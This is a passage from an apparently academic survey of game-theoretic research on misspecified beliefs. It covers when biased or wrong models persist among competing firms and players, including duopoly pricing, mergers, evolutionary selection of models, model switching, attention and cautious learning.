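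When the firms are wishful to different degrees, the more wishful firm produces more. Both sell at the same price, so the more wishful firm also earns more, as in the leader's outcome. A closing sentence in Heller and Winter's preprint states the reverse, but the formula before that sentence is for the price game and conflicts with their analysis of this game.

In every BBE of the duopoly, each firm produces at least its best reply, (1 − q)/2, to the other's output q. Adding these two conditions shows that total output is at least 2/3. Joint profit falls as total output rises above 1/2, so the Nash equilibrium gives the firms the highest joint profit of any BBE. One firm can gain from a bias, but only if the other loses more. Customers do at least as well as in the Nash equilibrium, because the price is never above the Nash price of 1/3.

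The sharing game from the previous section is another game of substitutes. In its mixed Nash equilibrium, each player shares half the time. Wishful players can share less often, because each believes the other shares half the time and so is indifferent between sharing and fighting. If both share equally often, they must share at least about 29% of the time for each to get the minimum payoff of 1. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each gets 1.5.

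### When pessimism pays

Heller and Winter illustrate the opposing case with a version of matching pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match, and player 2 wins 1 from player 1 if they differ. A player who chooses heads also gives the opponent 3, which is not deducted from her own payoff.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 4, 2 | −1, 4 |
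| Player 1: tails | 2, 1 | 1, −1 |

In this game, investing more means playing heads more often. Player 1 wants to match player 2's choice, so he prefers heads when she is likely to play heads. Player 2 wants their choices to differ, so she prefers tails when he is likely to play heads. In the only Nash equilibrium, each plays heads half the time and gets an average payoff of 1.5.

Now suppose both players play heads three quarters of the time, but each believes the other plays heads only half the time. Each is indifferent between heads and tails, so is willing to keep playing this way. On average, player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets 2, so both do better than in the Nash equilibrium.

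With correct beliefs, player 1 would always play heads, which would give him 2.75 if player 2 did not react. But if he plays heads more than three quarters of the time, player 2's belief function makes her think he plays it more than half the time, so she switches to tails and he gets −1. Player 2 would similarly gain from always playing tails if player 1 did not react. But if she plays heads less than three quarters of the time, he thinks she plays it less than half the time and switches to tails, which leaves her with at most 1. Each player's pessimism thus prevents a response that would make the opponent stop cooperating.

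Beliefs of this kind can support any pair of frequencies of heads that are both at least one half. In other equilibria, player 2 always plays heads and player 1 plays heads at most half the time. Player 2 need not be pessimistic in these equilibria, because she cannot play heads any more often.

Contests between a favourite and an underdog often have opposing differences. Effort hurts the opponent, so a player invests more by trying less hard. Either player can gain from pessimism because of how the opponent responds. A favourite who overestimates the underdog's effort tries harder, and the underdog then tends to give up some of his effort, which helps the favourite. An underdog who overestimates the favourite's effort tries less hard, and the favourite can then relax too, which helps the underdog. A market in which one firm sets its price and the other its quantity also has opposing differences.

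Heller and Winter argue that opposing cases are less common in economic life than complements and substitutes, so they predict that wishful thinking will be more common than pessimism. They do not count cases, so the prediction rests on their impression of how common each class is. It also assumes that biases can adapt to each kind of game. A person who was equally optimistic in every interaction would gain in some and lose in others, and the propositions do not cover the net effect. They also do not determine the size of a bias, since any overestimate from 0 to 0.28 is possible for symmetric duopolists.

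### How wrong should an analyst be?

A firm may misjudge its own customers even if it sees its rival correctly. Berman and Heller define an equilibrium for this case in which each firm chooses the strategy that looks best given its analysts' or algorithms' estimates, and no firm could earn more if its estimates were biased to a different degree. The definition follows the logic of BBE, but the error is about the game instead of the opponent.

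In the earlier example, each firm's average sales were 20 minus its own price plus 0.8 times its rival's price. A price rise of 1 really costs a firm 1 unit of sales, but its naive analyst estimated a loss of only 0.6. That number is the equilibrium bias for this market. To see why, let firm 2 believe that it loses α2 units of sales for each rise of 1 in its price p2. It is content with its price when its sales equal α2 × p2, which gives

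p2 = (20 + 0.8p1)/(1 + α2).

If firm 1 raises its price by 1, firm 2 therefore raises its own by 0.8/(1 + α2). Each unit of that increase sends 0.8 units of sales back to firm 1. Once firm 2 has reacted, firm 1's net loss of sales is

1 − 0.64/(1 + α2).

Firm 1 earns the most if its analyst reports this net loss. When both firms have the same bias, α = 1 − 0.64/(1 + α), so α² = 0.36 and α = 0.6. A firm with this bias loses 1 unit of sales when it raises its price by 1, then regains 0.4 when its rival responds by raising its own price by 0.5. The estimate of 0.6 understates the sales the firm would lose if its rival's price stayed fixed, but it correctly measures the loss after the rival responds.

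The effect on profits reverses when firms choose quantities. Suppose that each firm's price equals 1 minus its own quantity minus 0.8 times its rival's. The same calculation again gives a bias of 0.6, because each firm underestimates how much its own output lowers its price. Both therefore produce more, about 0.417 each instead of 0.357, and each firm's profit falls from 0.128 to 0.104. Berman and Heller prove more generally that, with complements, both firms do better in a naive analytics equilibrium than in the Nash equilibrium, and that with substitutes both do worse.

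The duopoly in which the firms sell identical products is an extreme case. As described earlier, each firm may believe that an extra unit of output lowers the price by b, when the true figure is 1. The most profitable belief for firm 1 is b2/(1 + b2), where b2 is firm 2's belief. If firm 2 is correct, firm 1 does best to believe 1/2. If firm 2 believes 1/2, firm 1's best belief is 1/3, and if firm 2 believes 1/3, it is 1/4, and so on. Each firm gains by underestimating its effect on the price more than its rival does, and the only stable pair of beliefs is zero for both. A firm that believes it has no effect on the price keeps expanding until the price is zero, so both firms earn nothing, whereas each would earn at least 1/16 in a BBE.

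Firms also tend to overspend on advertising. Berman and Heller find that in equilibrium firms overestimate how effective their advertisements are, which they say matches what researchers have observed. For example, suppose a firm that advertises an amount x earns x(1 − 0.4y) − x²/2, where y is its rival's advertising. An overoptimistic firm advertises more, which makes its rival's advertisements less effective and leads the rival to cut back. In equilibrium, both firms overestimate the effectiveness of their own advertising by 25%. Each then advertises 0.83 instead of 0.71, and profits fall from 0.255 to 0.208. If only one firm corrected its estimate, it would earn 0.195, because its rival would advertise more.

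The observed overestimates are weaker evidence for this theory than they may seem. If a firm aims an advertisement at likely buyers, an analyst who compares people who saw it with people who did not will overestimate its effect, whether or not the error is profitable. A more distinctive prediction of the theory is that the size of the error should depend on competition.

### More competitors, and mergers

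The naive analyst's error is useful only because rivals react to the firm's price. With many rivals, each reacts less to that price, so the useful error is smaller. The next table extends the pricing example to more firms. Each firm's sales still equal 20 minus its own price plus 0.8 times its rivals' average price.

| Number of firms | Equilibrium estimate of the sales lost per unit of price (true value 1) | Price | Profit per firm |
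|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 25.0 | 375 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 20.7 | 328 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 18.6 | 303 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 17.5 | 289 |
| Any number, with correct estimates | 1 | 16.7 | 278 |

With correct estimates, the number of firms does not affect the price in this example, because customers respond to the rivals' average price however many rivals there are. So the whole difference between 17.5 and 25 comes from the change in bias.

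A merger can therefore raise prices in two ways. Suppose that two of three firms merge, keep both products and always change the two prices together. The merged firm keeps the sale when a customer switches from one of its products to the other, so it charges more. Merger economists expect this effect even when firms estimate demand correctly. The merger also makes a larger bias profitable, because each of the two remaining firms now faces a single rival whose price responds more to its own. In the new equilibrium, each firm estimates that raising its price would lose it only 68% of the sales it would actually lose, compared with 77% before the merger.

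| | Price before the merger | Merged firm's price | Other firm's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates | 16.7 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| Naive analytics, bias unchanged by the merger | 20.7 | 27.9 | 24.0 |
| Naive analytics, bias adjusts | 20.7 | 30.2 | 26.2 |

A regulator who assumed that the firms knew their demand would predict that the merged firm's price rises by 6.4, but it eventually rises by 9.5. Data on past prices might not help. With no production costs, a firm that knows its demand sets its price so that its sales equal the price times the sales it would actually lose by raising the price by one. Before the merger, each firm sells about 15.9 units at a price of 20.7, so a regulator using this rule would infer that a firm loses 0.77 units of sales per unit increase in price, and would make the same mistake as the firms.

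The last part of the price rise could take a long time to appear, since firms would first have to replace their analysts or algorithms with more biased ones.

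## Competition between correct and wrong models in a population

Replacing analysts when profits are low is one way profitable errors can become common. Economists study this kind of selection with the indirect evolutionary approach. Each person in a large population has some trait, such as a taste for fairness or a theory of how a market works. The trait guides how she plays a game, and the true payoffs determine how well she does. Traits that lead to higher payoffs become more common through inheritance or imitation. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari applied the approach to preferences in 1992, and Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya developed it further in 2007.

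Heller and Winter give an evolutionary argument of this kind for biased-belief equilibrium (BBE). Suppose everyone in a population has the same function and any two of them are in a strong BBE when they meet. A few newcomers with a different function would then do no better than the majority in any equilibrium of their games against its members.

### How models compete

*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability*, by Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober, applies the approach to people who learn within a wrong model. Esponda and Pouzo describe research on which wrong models persist as newly emerging.

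In He and Libgober's framework, a population contains two groups, each with its own model of the game. Each model has some free parameters, which the group's members estimate from experience. Players meet at random and recognise which group their opponent belongs to. They also know that the game is the same whoever the opponent is, so each player fits one set of parameters to all her matches, and the group she meets more often has more influence on the estimate. In equilibrium, her estimate fits the data from her matches as well as her model allows, and she plays a best reply to each group given that estimate.

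The stability test compares a resident model, which almost everyone holds, with an entrant model, which only a few people hold. The resident model is stable against the entrant if, whenever the entrants' share is small enough, residents earn at least as much as entrants in every equilibrium. It is fragile if residents earn less in every equilibrium. He and Libgober assume that the groups' shares change much more slowly than people learn, so beliefs settle before the shares move.

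### An invasion of the duopoly

Suppose residents in the duopoly know that each extra unit of total output lowers the price by 1. Entrants are certain that it lowers the price by b, and learn only the intercept of the demand curve. Everyone sees the price and their rival's quantity.

An entrant is content with an output of x when the price equals bx. A resident that recognises the entrant best-replies with (1 − x)/2, which makes the price (1 − x)/2 as well. Setting this equal to bx gives

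x = 1/(1 + 2b).

At b = 1 the entrant produces 1/3 and earns 1/9, just as the residents do. At b = 1/2 it produces the leader's quantity of 1/2 and earns 1/8, while the residents still earn 1/9 in matches with one another. The entrant estimates the intercept at 5/8 instead of the true 1, and so predicts a price of 5/8 − 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/4. This is the actual price, so its matches against residents never contradict its model.

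As entrants with b = 1/2 become more common, they meet each other more often and their estimate of the intercept falls. Once nearly everyone is biased, the estimate is 3/5. By the earlier formula, each firm then produces 1/(2 + b) = 2/5 and earns 0.08 at a price of 1/5. A firm with this estimate produces 3/5 − q/2 against a rival that produces q. A rare correct firm therefore produces 4/15 and its biased rival produces 7/15. The price is 4/15, so the correct firm earns 16/225, or about 0.071, which is less than the 0.08 that biased firms earn against each other.

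| Share of biased firms | Average profit of a correct firm | Average profit of a biased firm |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| Half | 0.089 | 0.100 |
| Almost all | 0.071 | 0.080 |

Firms with biased beliefs earn more than firms with correct beliefs, whatever share of the population is biased, so the bias spreads to every firm and persists. Each firm then earns less than it did when all firms had correct beliefs.

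Larger errors would not spread among these firms. When a newcomer produces q, a biased firm produces 3/5 − q/2, so the newcomer earns q(2/5 − q/2). This profit is highest at q = 2/5, the quantity that the biased firms already produce, so a newcomer with any other belief about b earns less. The same calculation for other values shows that 1/2 is the only belief about b with this property.

By contrast, when two firms met only each other, each gained by underestimating its effect on the price more than its rival did, until both believed the effect was zero. The results differ because the firms learn from different data. In a large population, one unusual rival does not change a firm's estimate of demand, so the firm cuts output by half a unit for each unit that rival adds. A firm with b = 1/2 that learns from a single rival also lowers its estimate of demand, so it cuts output by two thirds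 of a unit, and this larger cut rewards the rival for underestimating its own effect on the price even more.

Which error is profitable also depends on who meets whom. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), an earlier version of He and Libgober's paper, raises this issue. If firms in the duopoly met only their own type, those with b = 2 would do best, each producing 1/4 and earning 1/8. These firms overestimate their effect on the price, whereas random matching favours firms that underestimate it.

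An inflexible belief can fail to take over even if it does well at first. The stubborn firm, which always believes its rival produces nothing, also earns 1/8 against correct firms but earns nothing against other stubborn firms. Stubborn and correct firms earn the same, about 0.102, when 2 in 11 firms are stubborn. Above that share, stubborn firms earn less than correct ones.

### When an invader has to learn

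An entrant that considered several values of b, including the correct one, could learn the truth from its data and would gain no advantage over the residents. He and Libgober point out that a model can make the correct model fragile only if it excludes some belief that the correct model allows.

They also construct an entrant model that earns as much as any entrant can against correct residents. Its holders have an illusion of control, meaning they think the result depends only on their own action. In the duopoly, such a firm believes that an output of x sells at a price of (1 − x)/2, whatever its rival does, so it produces 1/2. A rival with the correct model responds by producing 1/4, so the price is 1/4, as the firm expected.

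If there is only one game, a fixed belief of this kind is enough to invade. But people may face different games at different times without being told which one they are in, and a fixed belief gives them the same response to an opponent in every game. He and Libgober therefore consider an invader with one illusion-of-control theory for each game. It learns from its results which theory fits, then acts as a leader would in that game. They prove that this invader beats the correct model if, in at least one of the games, a leader would earn more than in the best symmetric Nash equilibrium. The proof requires, among other conditions, that results differ enough between games for the invader to tell which one it is playing.

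The paper's numerical example has two equally likely games, A and B, and three actions. Under any fixed belief, at least one of these actions is a best reply to action 3. For each possible best reply, there is an equilibrium in which the entrant earns no more against residents with the correct model than the table shows.

| Player | Game A | Game B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct resident | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
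| Learner with an illusion of control | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Fixed belief: action 1 is a best reply to 3 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Fixed belief: action 2 is a best reply to 3 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Fixed belief: action 3 is a best reply to 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The learner earns 0.40, while no fixed belief is guaranteed to beat the residents' average of 0.35. This happens only if the games differ enough. If an extra unit of output lowered the price by 1 in one market and by 1.001 in another, a single fixed belief would do well in both.

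### An error that fails when rare and succeeds when common

A wrong model can lead to different estimates depending on which opponents a player faces, so its success may depend on how common it already is. He and Libgober show this with an investment game. In one numerical version, each player invests 1 or 2, and productivity equals the sum of the two investments plus noise. A player earns her investment times productivity, minus a cost of 5.5 if she invests 2.

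| Average payoff to the player who | Opponent invests 1 | Opponent invests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| invests 1 | 2 | 3 |
| invests 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Investing 1 is always better for the individual, but both players do better if both invest 2. Correct players always invest 1. Biased players believe that productivity is k times total investment, minus 6, and learn k from experience. Since productivity really equals total investment, their best estimate is k = 1 + 6/(total investment). They therefore overestimate k most when investment is low.

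When biased players are rare, they mostly meet correct players, who invest 1. The biased players invest 2, so total investment is 3 and they estimate k at 3. With that estimate, they expect to earn 0.5 from investing 2 and 0 from investing 1, so they keep investing 2. They earn the 0.5 they expect, while correct players earn 2 against one another and 3 against biased players.

When nearly everyone is biased, most pairs invest 2 each and the estimate of k falls to 2.5. Biased players still invest 2 with each other and earn 2.5. But against a correct player they now expect −2.5 from investing 2 and −1 from investing 1, so they invest 1, and a rare correct player earns only 2. He and Libgober call this a stability reversal. They prove that it cannot happen between two fixed beliefs, because then the outcome of a match would not depend on how common each type is. An experimenter who introduced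 a few biased people into a correct population would conclude that the error harmed them, and would miss that it could sustain itself once widespread.

### Correct and averaging players side by side

In other games, neither model drives out the other. He and Libgober study a form of the centipede game in which some players use analogy classes, and so expect the opponent to take with the same probability at each of his decisions. Suppose there are six decisions and total payoffs rise by 2 with each pass. If a player passes and her opponent takes at the next decision, she gets 3 less than if she had taken. Chance decides who moves first.

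Two correct players stop at once and earn nothing. Averaging players keep passing until the last decision, and a correct player who meets one passes too, then takes just before the averaging player would. The average payoffs are:

| Player | Against a correct player | Against an averaging player |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 6.5 |
| Averaging | 2.5 | 5 |

Averaging players earn more than correct players against correct opponents, but less against averaging opponents. The two types earn the same when five eighths of the population are averaging players. Above that share, correct players earn more, and below it, averaging players do, so the population returns to this mixture.

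For K decisions, a gain of g from each pass and a loss of ℓ when the opponent takes next, the stable share of averaging players is

1 − ℓ/[g(K − 2)].

This is always more than half under the conditions of the result, and it rises with the length of the game and the gain from passing. The result relies on an equilibrium in which averaging players pass for as long as possible. In other equilibria, they always take immediately, so they never learn that opponents would pass.

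The result also depends on both players gaining when the game continues. He and Libgober compare this game with one in which the player who takes gets the whole pot and the other gets nothing. If play again continues as long as possible, correct players earn more than averaging players whatever the share of each in the population, so averaging would disappear.

### If nobody can see who is wrong

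An error cannot change an opponent's behaviour if the opponent cannot detect it. He and Libgober acknowledge that their results can change dramatically if players never learn which group an opponent belongs to. Suppose there is only one game and players know how often opponents use each strategy. Both groups then face the same mixture of opponents, and players with the correct model already choose the best reply to it, so players with a wrong model cannot earn more.

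Partial recognition leaves room for smaller errors. Suppose that a rare entrant always produces the same quantity, and that a resident recognises it with probability r and otherwise produces 1/3. An entrant that produces 1/2 earns 1/8 when its rival recognises it and 1/12 when it does not, so it beats the residents only if r is above 2/3. An entrant that produces 1/3 + d gains, on average,

rd/6 − (1 − r/2)d²

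compared with a resident. For a small enough d this is positive whenever r is above zero. But if r is 0.1, the best the entrant can do is to produce about 0.342, which raises its profit by less than a tenth of one per cent. Selection this weak could easily lose out to chance.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied partial recognition of preferences. They found that a stable outcome must be efficient if players always see each other's preferences, and must be a Nash equilibrium if they never do. The first finding is consistent with the duopoly, where an error that makes every firm poorer is stable, because the duopoly calculation allowed only different beliefs about b, while they allow any preferences to arise. If any preferences could arise in the duopoly, a type could produce 2/5 against the majority and 1/4 against its own kind. It would earn the same as the majority in most matches and 1/8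 when it met its own kind, so it could spread.

He and Libgober expect their main results to hold if recognition is likely enough, and Heller and Winter extend their own results to partial recognition. The objection is weaker for two firms that face each other every year than for strangers. A long-standing rival can see that a firm overproduces and adjust without knowing why. Strangers would need a reputation or some other visible sign to recognize the error.

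### Selection without opponents

In He and Libgober's framework, no model can beat the correct one if other people's actions do not affect a player's payoff. A wrong model can still survive if the alternatives people try are also wrong. Fudenberg and Lanzani study this possibility in a population where each generation estimates its models from the previous generation's results, and models that lead to better actions spread. They then let a few people adopt a larger model, which adds new possibilities to the old ones.

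A self-confirming equilibrium can survive any such enlargement, because the existing belief already predicts everything that people observe and no new theory can fit better. A Berk-Nash equilibrium with visible errors is more vulnerable, but a theory that fits better does not always lead to a better action. Suppose people face a much higher tax rate on income above a threshold, and choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5, with true average payoffs of about 2.50, 2.80 and 2.60. People who think that tax is a fixed share of income choose 5. A few then consider that the rate might rise smoothly with income. Their data come from incomes near the threshold, where the rate jumps, so they conclude that it rises steeply everywhere and choose 3. Their theory fits the data better but does not spread, because they earn less than the people who choose 5.

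Fudenberg and Lanzani also revisit the seller who can charge 2 or 10. They limit the slopes she considers to between 3 and 10/3, which creates many equilibria, with between 7/8 and 35/36 of sellers charging 2, the better price. They then let some sellers consider slightly more slopes and intercepts. If about 97% or less of the sellers charge 2, these newcomers revise the slope upwards to fit the data, so they charge 2, do better than average and break the old equilibrium. If the share is 35/36, or about 97.2%, the newcomers mainly have to explain high demand at the low price, so they revise the intercept upwards, charge 10 and earn 20 instead of 68. In this example, the wrong model therefore survives only when it does little damage, because almost all sellers already charge the better price.

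New models can also help people who do not adopt them. If adopters try an action that nobody else was taking, people who hold the old model may learn from the results that this action is better. Fudenberg and Lanzani show that this can end the old behaviour even if the adopters earn less.

In *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024) call one bias more harmful than another if it gives a lower average true payoff in every decision problem. One of their examples is a person who reacts too strongly or too weakly to good and bad news about her ability. A smaller distortion is better after a single piece of news, but after many pieces, all that matters is whether she treats good and bad news alike. Someone who underreacts severely but equally to both eventually does better than someone with a tiny bias towards good news, because equal underreaction leaves the balance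 of the evidence unchanged.

Frick and colleagues also find that some biases do better than correct learning even when there is no opponent to influence. This can happen when a person is unsure both about the facts that matter for her decision and about how reliable her evidence is. Some errors then speed up learning about the facts.

### Learning from payoffs instead of fit

A person whose model excludes the truth might do better without Bayes' rule. Massari and Newton (2020), in *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models*, give the example of someone who bets on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. She considers only two possible probabilities of heads, 45% and 90%. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution is about 0.13 for 45% and 0.15 for 90%, so Bayes' rule leads her to 45%. She bets on tails and wins 30% of the time. If she instead judged each theory by how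 well its recommended bets had paid, she would settle on 90%, bet on heads and win 70% of the time.

Massari and Newton use this idea to define a misspecified Nash equilibrium, in which each player holds a belief from her model that leads her to the action with the highest true payoff, given what the others do. The seller with two prices could hold any belief that made her charge 2, and would have no reason to mix. If a population's learning rule leads to behaviour that is not such an equilibrium, people with a different rule can invade. *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option* (Massari and Newton, 2022) proposes a goal that combines fit with payoffs. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) also finds that some non-Bayesian rules outperform Bayes' rule when the model is wrong.

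This advantage can disappear when opponents respond to a player's type. In the duopoly, a firm that is certain that b = 1/2 and follows Bayes' rule estimates the intercept at 5/8 and earns the leader's profit of 1/8 against a correct rival. If it instead chose the intercept that led to the most profitable output given its rival's current output, it would settle on an intercept of 1/2, produce 1/3 and earn only 1/9.

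## Whether a player who tests her model gives it up

Most of the players described so far never ask whether their model is wrong. Suppose they now check its forecasts against their records. In the duopoly, two firms are certain that each extra unit they sell lowers the price by 2. They correctly predict the price at their equilibrium output of 1/4, so no test of their forecasts can reject the model while output stays there. The seller who charges 2 or 10, however, mispredicts her sales at both prices, so a test on a long enough record of sales would reject her model. But a player has to run the test, and if she rejects her model, she needs another to replace it.

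### Switching to a model that fits better

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies one decision maker who uses one model at a time and keeps a rival in reserve. She updates her beliefs within each model by Bayes' rule and chooses the action that looks best under the current one. Each round she also calculates the Bayes factor,

λ = probability of her whole record under the rival / probability of her whole record under the current model.

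A model usually contains several candidates, so each of these probabilities is an average over the candidates, weighted by her initial prior. She switches to the rival if λ rises above a threshold α > 1, and switches back if λ falls below 1/α. A model persists against a rival if, with positive probability, she eventually settles on the model for good.

A high threshold delays the rejection of a model that keeps mispredicting, but does not prevent it. If the seller's sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 3, and her rival model is the true demand line, the logarithm of λ rises by about 0.06 a round. λ then passes a threshold of 100 after roughly 80 rounds, and one of a million after roughly 240.

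Ba proves that a model can persist against every possible alternative, including the truth, only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that its holder can reach. This means that someone who never considered another model must have a positive probability of eventually taking only that equilibrium's actions. A model with such an equilibrium does persist if the player's starting beliefs favour it strongly enough. A firm that is certain of a slope of 2 meets the condition if it chooses from a finite list of outputs and its rival always produces 1/4, but the two-price seller does not meet it.

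The rival model need not be very different from the player's own. When the opponent plays A half the time but the player considers only 40% and 75%, a rival could move both figures a tenth of the way towards the truth, to 41% and 72.5%. This rival fits only slightly better, but λ still passes 100 after about 1,200 rounds.

A model with visible errors can survive if the player considers only similar models that share one of its assumptions. An earlier version of Ba's paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, gives the example of a worker whose average output is the sum of his effort and ability, multiplied by his teammate's ability. His average performance review is the square of his own ability. His ability is 1 and his teammate's is 3, but he thinks both are 2. He chooses an effort of 2 and expects an average output of 8 and an average review of 4, but the actual averages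 are 9 and 1.

The reviews suggest that he overrates himself. But if he insists that he is at least as able as his teammate, he cannot lower his opinion of himself without lowering his opinion of her too. That would lower his output forecast, which is already too low. With the noise levels in the example, the worse fit to output outweighs the better fit to the reviews, so he can keep his model.

### Why a correct rival may not take over

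A firm that produces 1/4 would still predict a price of 1/2 if it used the correct slope of 1 and an intercept of 3/4, so λ stops changing. If price shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1, producing 3/8 for about six rounds would typically raise λ above 100. But Ba's decision maker does not experiment to compare models, and this firm expects that producing 3/8 would cut its profit.

A player could still switch models by chance. The threshold α limits this risk, because the probability that any given rival model ever fits the record α times better than the true odds is at most 1/α, however long the record. With a threshold of 20, a player who starts close enough to a suitable self-confirming equilibrium has at least about a 95% chance of never switching.

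Starting beliefs matter because spreading a model's prior widely counts against it in the Bayes factor. Suppose a player gives a prior of 5% to the candidate that fits in equilibrium, and the data eventually rule out all her others. A rival model that gives nearly all its prior to that candidate will eventually make her record about 20 times as probable as her own model does. Ba shows that a model can persist against every rival only if its prior on such equilibrium candidates is at least 1/α.

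The same penalty can count against a correct model. Suppose a simple wrong model has 90% of its prior on a candidate that fits perfectly in equilibrium, while the correct model's prior is split equally among 50 candidates, only one of which fits. The record becomes about 45 times as probable under the wrong model. Ba concludes that some wrong models are more robust than correct ones. A low threshold therefore also makes a correct model easier to abandon after an unlucky start.

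Considering many rivals at once increases this danger. In one of Ba's examples, the threshold could be 5, with seven outcomes that are in truth equally likely. The player starts with this correct model but also considers seven rivals, each giving a different outcome a probability of about 6/7 or more. Whichever outcome occurs first, one rival gave it at least about six times the probability that the correct model did. That ratio exceeds the threshold, so she switches to that rival. She now believes that a cheap precaution makes a bad outcome less likely, and she takes it every time. All the models assign the same probabilities to what happens after the precaution, so she never gets evidence against her new one. Ba's remedy is a threshold higher than the number of rivals.

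Ba also uses the theory to explain why overconfidence might outlast underconfidence. An artist's average sales equal demand times the sum of his effort and talent. He chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of 0, 1.5 or 5. His talent is 1 and demand is 2, so he should choose 1. If he is certain that his talent is 2, he can settle on making no effort and believing that demand is 1, because he then expects average sales of 2 and gets them. If he is certain that his talent is 0, he averages sales of 4 with an effort of 1, so he infers that demand is 4 and that an effort of 2 is best. With that effort he averages sales of 6, so he infers that demand is 3 and that an effort of 1 is best after all. No single level of demand explains both results, so he eventually gives up his model if he has a correct one to compare it with.

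The contrast in this example depends on effort coming in whole steps. If the artist could choose any level of effort, with the same cost formula a(a + 0.5), the underconfident version could settle at an effort of about 1.44, with an estimated demand of 3.39. His sales forecast would then be correct, so a test would not detect any error in it.

### Testing a model on its own

Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, study a different test. Their decision maker also affects the data she learns from, but she checks whether her current model fits those data rather than comparing it with a particular rival. If the model passes, she uses it to choose her policy, and if it fails, she selects another. They find that when she updates her estimates slowly enough, she uses one model almost all the time.

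The two-price seller would fail this test even if she knew of no better demand line. Under Ba's rule, she would keep her model until she had a rival model that fitted sufficiently better. At an output of 1/4, the duopolists would pass under either rule because their forecasts are right.

*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* describes both approaches, along with a 2017 paper by Cho and Kasa, as selecting models by goodness of fit, whereas its own approach selects them by payoffs. The difference matters for a firm whose wrong slope earns it the leader's profit. A test of fit doesn't count that profit, so the firm keeps the slope only while its forecasts stay accurate.

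### Data that a player ignores

A player may have the evidence against her model and never look at it. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) describes a patient who is sure that she rarely recovers quickly from a cold without a certain medicine, but is unsure how quickly she recovers with it, so she times her recovery only when she takes it. The medicine has no effect, but she would have to time her other colds to find out.

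In their framework, a decision maker may ignore anything that seems useless under her model. They call an error attentionally stable if she can do this and the data she still notices do not become infinitely less likely under her model than under the correct one. They assume that she can see the payoff every option would have given and can look up past data at any time, so her error survives because she ignores information that is available to her.

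This changes the conclusion about the two-price seller. If she is certain that the intercept is 40, she needs only her total revenue and the number of rounds at each price to estimate the slope. Her average revenue matches her forecast, so she can discard the separate sales figures that would reveal her error. If she also had to estimate the intercept, she would need her total sales. These average 33.1 a round, while her best-fitting line implies 32.6, so being less certain would help her discover the error. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call this incidental learning.

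They also find that overly coarse categories tend to be more stable than overly fine ones. This supports the analogy classes described earlier, since a player who is certain that her opponent behaves the same way at every decision has no reason to keep separate records.

It is harder to explain why the stubborn firm in biased-belief equilibrium would keep its belief. It is certain of its rival's output, so it may see no reason to study prices, but it would see from its accounts that it earns only half the profit it expects. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues make a similar point about a bagel seller who tracks his total profit. He is more likely to notice a mistake about sales at the price he charges than one about sales at another price, even if the second mistake costs him more. The duopolists' wrong slope is a mistake about outputs they do not choose, so they would not discover it from their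 accounts.

### Acting cautiously instead of switching

A player who doubts all her models may keep using them but avoid actions that would turn out badly if the models were wrong. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies a single decision maker who becomes less cautious when one of her models explains past results well. If she blames too much unexplained evidence on chance, her actions converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. If she becomes dissatisfied with her models more quickly, she may remain cautious in the long run.

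Her behaviour can also cycle. For example, bad surprises from a risky action might lead her to switch to a safe one whose results she predicts well. Her worry then fades, she returns to the risky action, and the surprises begin again.

Formenti brings caution into games. In the following example, player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
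| Safe | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1 |

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time. Suppose that player 1 sees every action and correctly believes that player 2 plays Left with probability q = 1/2, but does not fully trust this belief. She values each action at

the minimum, over all x from 0 to 1, of [her average payoff if player 2 plays Left with probability x] + (x − q)².

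The squared term makes possibilities further from her belief count for less. Safe is worth 1/2 whatever player 2 does. Risky is worth x + (x − 1/2)², which has a minimum of 1/4 at x = 0. She therefore strictly prefers Safe and will not mix, so the Nash equilibrium is not self-confirming under this kind of caution.

Player 1 is willing to mix only if player 2 plays Left three quarters of the time, because the lowest value of x + (x − 3/4)² is then 1/2, the same as for Safe. If player 2 is equally cautious, he is willing to do this as long as player 1 chooses each row half the time. Player 1 then earns 0.625 on average, compared with 0.5 in the Nash equilibrium. Her caution raises her payoff here only because player 2 behaves differently, much as pessimism can raise a player's payoff in a biased-belief equilibrium.

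Caution can also remove a pure Nash equilibrium. If player 2 always plays Left, Risky is worth 3/4 to player 1, so she chooses it. But if she is so fearful that the squared term counts for less than half as much, Risky is worth less than 1/2 and she switches to Safe. This contrasts with the earlier finding that aversion to unknown odds makes more outcomes self-confirming. Formenti shows that every pure Nash equilibrium survives if players treat as impossible any action their beliefs rule out, as they do when the Kullback-Leibler divergence replaces the squared term.

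Formenti's concept requires beliefs to predict feedback correctly, so it excludes the two-price seller's beliefs. The concept describes steady states in large anonymous populations but does not specify how players would learn to reach them.

### When the opponent reacts to a change of model

The results on switching, testing and attention concern a single decision maker. Ba's framework also assumes that the odds of each outcome depend only on her current action, in a way that never changes. That assumption can fail in a duopoly, because a firm's rival may respond when the firm adopts a new model.

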